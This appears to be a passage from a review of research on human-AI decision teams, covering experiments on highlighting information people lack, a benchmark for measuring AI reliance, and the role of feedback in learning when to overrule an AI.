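Highlighting information that people lack can help them use it. In the experiment on SHAP explanations described earlier, 421 people estimated house prices. Guo and colleagues disguised two facts about each house as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so that only the AI could make good use of them. Highlighting the information people lacked reduced their average error by 6.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for ordinary SHAP and 6.0 for the prediction alone. With an equally accurate AI that didn't use the two disguised facts,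 the reduction was only 5.3 points. The experiment doesn't show synergy, because the researchers built the gap in people's knowledge into the task and measured the gains against the human alone.

The same approach can also show why a team falls short. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* separates following the AI too often or too rarely from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose the person and the AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right in 60 of them. Someone who sides with the AI in 60 cases chosen at random will be right in only 52 on average, even though they follow it as often as they should. On the law-school questions, the paper attributes most of the teams' loss to following the AI in the wrong cases. Telling people to trust the AI less would therefore have helped little, because they needed a way to recognise its mistakes.

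The benchmark relies on an estimate of how well an ideal user would do, and that estimate can be too high. Every review or scan is different, so a program that memorises the test cases will look like an ideal user with perfect judgment. Guo, Ustun and Hullman reduce this risk by grouping similar cases and checking the result on new ones, but the estimate then depends on how the cases are grouped. The main analysis of the law-school questions used a generous version of the benchmark, in which the ideal user already knows how often the AI is right on each question. The paper reports the same conclusions with a stricter version.

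### Time to learn from mistakes

People have to find out where an AI fails to know when to overrule it. Berger and colleagues argue that most experiments give participants no chance to do so. In the typical study from the 2024 review, participants had one session with about 30 cases and no practice, and never learned the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed over time.

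Average synergy was 0.12 with feedback (95% interval −0.28 to 0.34) and −0.17 without it (−0.37 to 0.00). The estimated difference was 0.34, but its interval ran from −0.01 to 0.69, so feedback may have made no difference. The association was stronger in studies with explanations (see the previous section), but it is only a correlation.

A short session shows little about what an experienced team could do, especially when the AI is good, because users see few of its mistakes. In 30 cases, a 90% accurate AI makes about three mistakes, and few people could learn a pattern from three examples, even with feedback. If one kind of mistake accounts for a fifth of that AI's errors, a user would need about 500 cases to see it ten times.

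But learning doesn't always lead to synergy. Berger and colleagues found in three studies with case-by-case results that people learned to follow a better AI when the task gave them useful signals. When people follow the AI more often, the team's accuracy gets closer to the AI's, but to beat the AI, they also have to learn when it is wrong. And in the fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, the benefit of showing people evidence disappeared as they gained experience.

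A direct test would assign people at random to work with or without feedback, and with or without explanations, over several weeks. It would then compare their later decisions with the AI's on the same new cases. The test should also let developers use the outcomes to correct the AI's confidence scores or retrain it. In some jobs, neither the people nor the AI would get full feedback. A bank can see whether the people it lends to repay, but it never learns whether those it refused would have.
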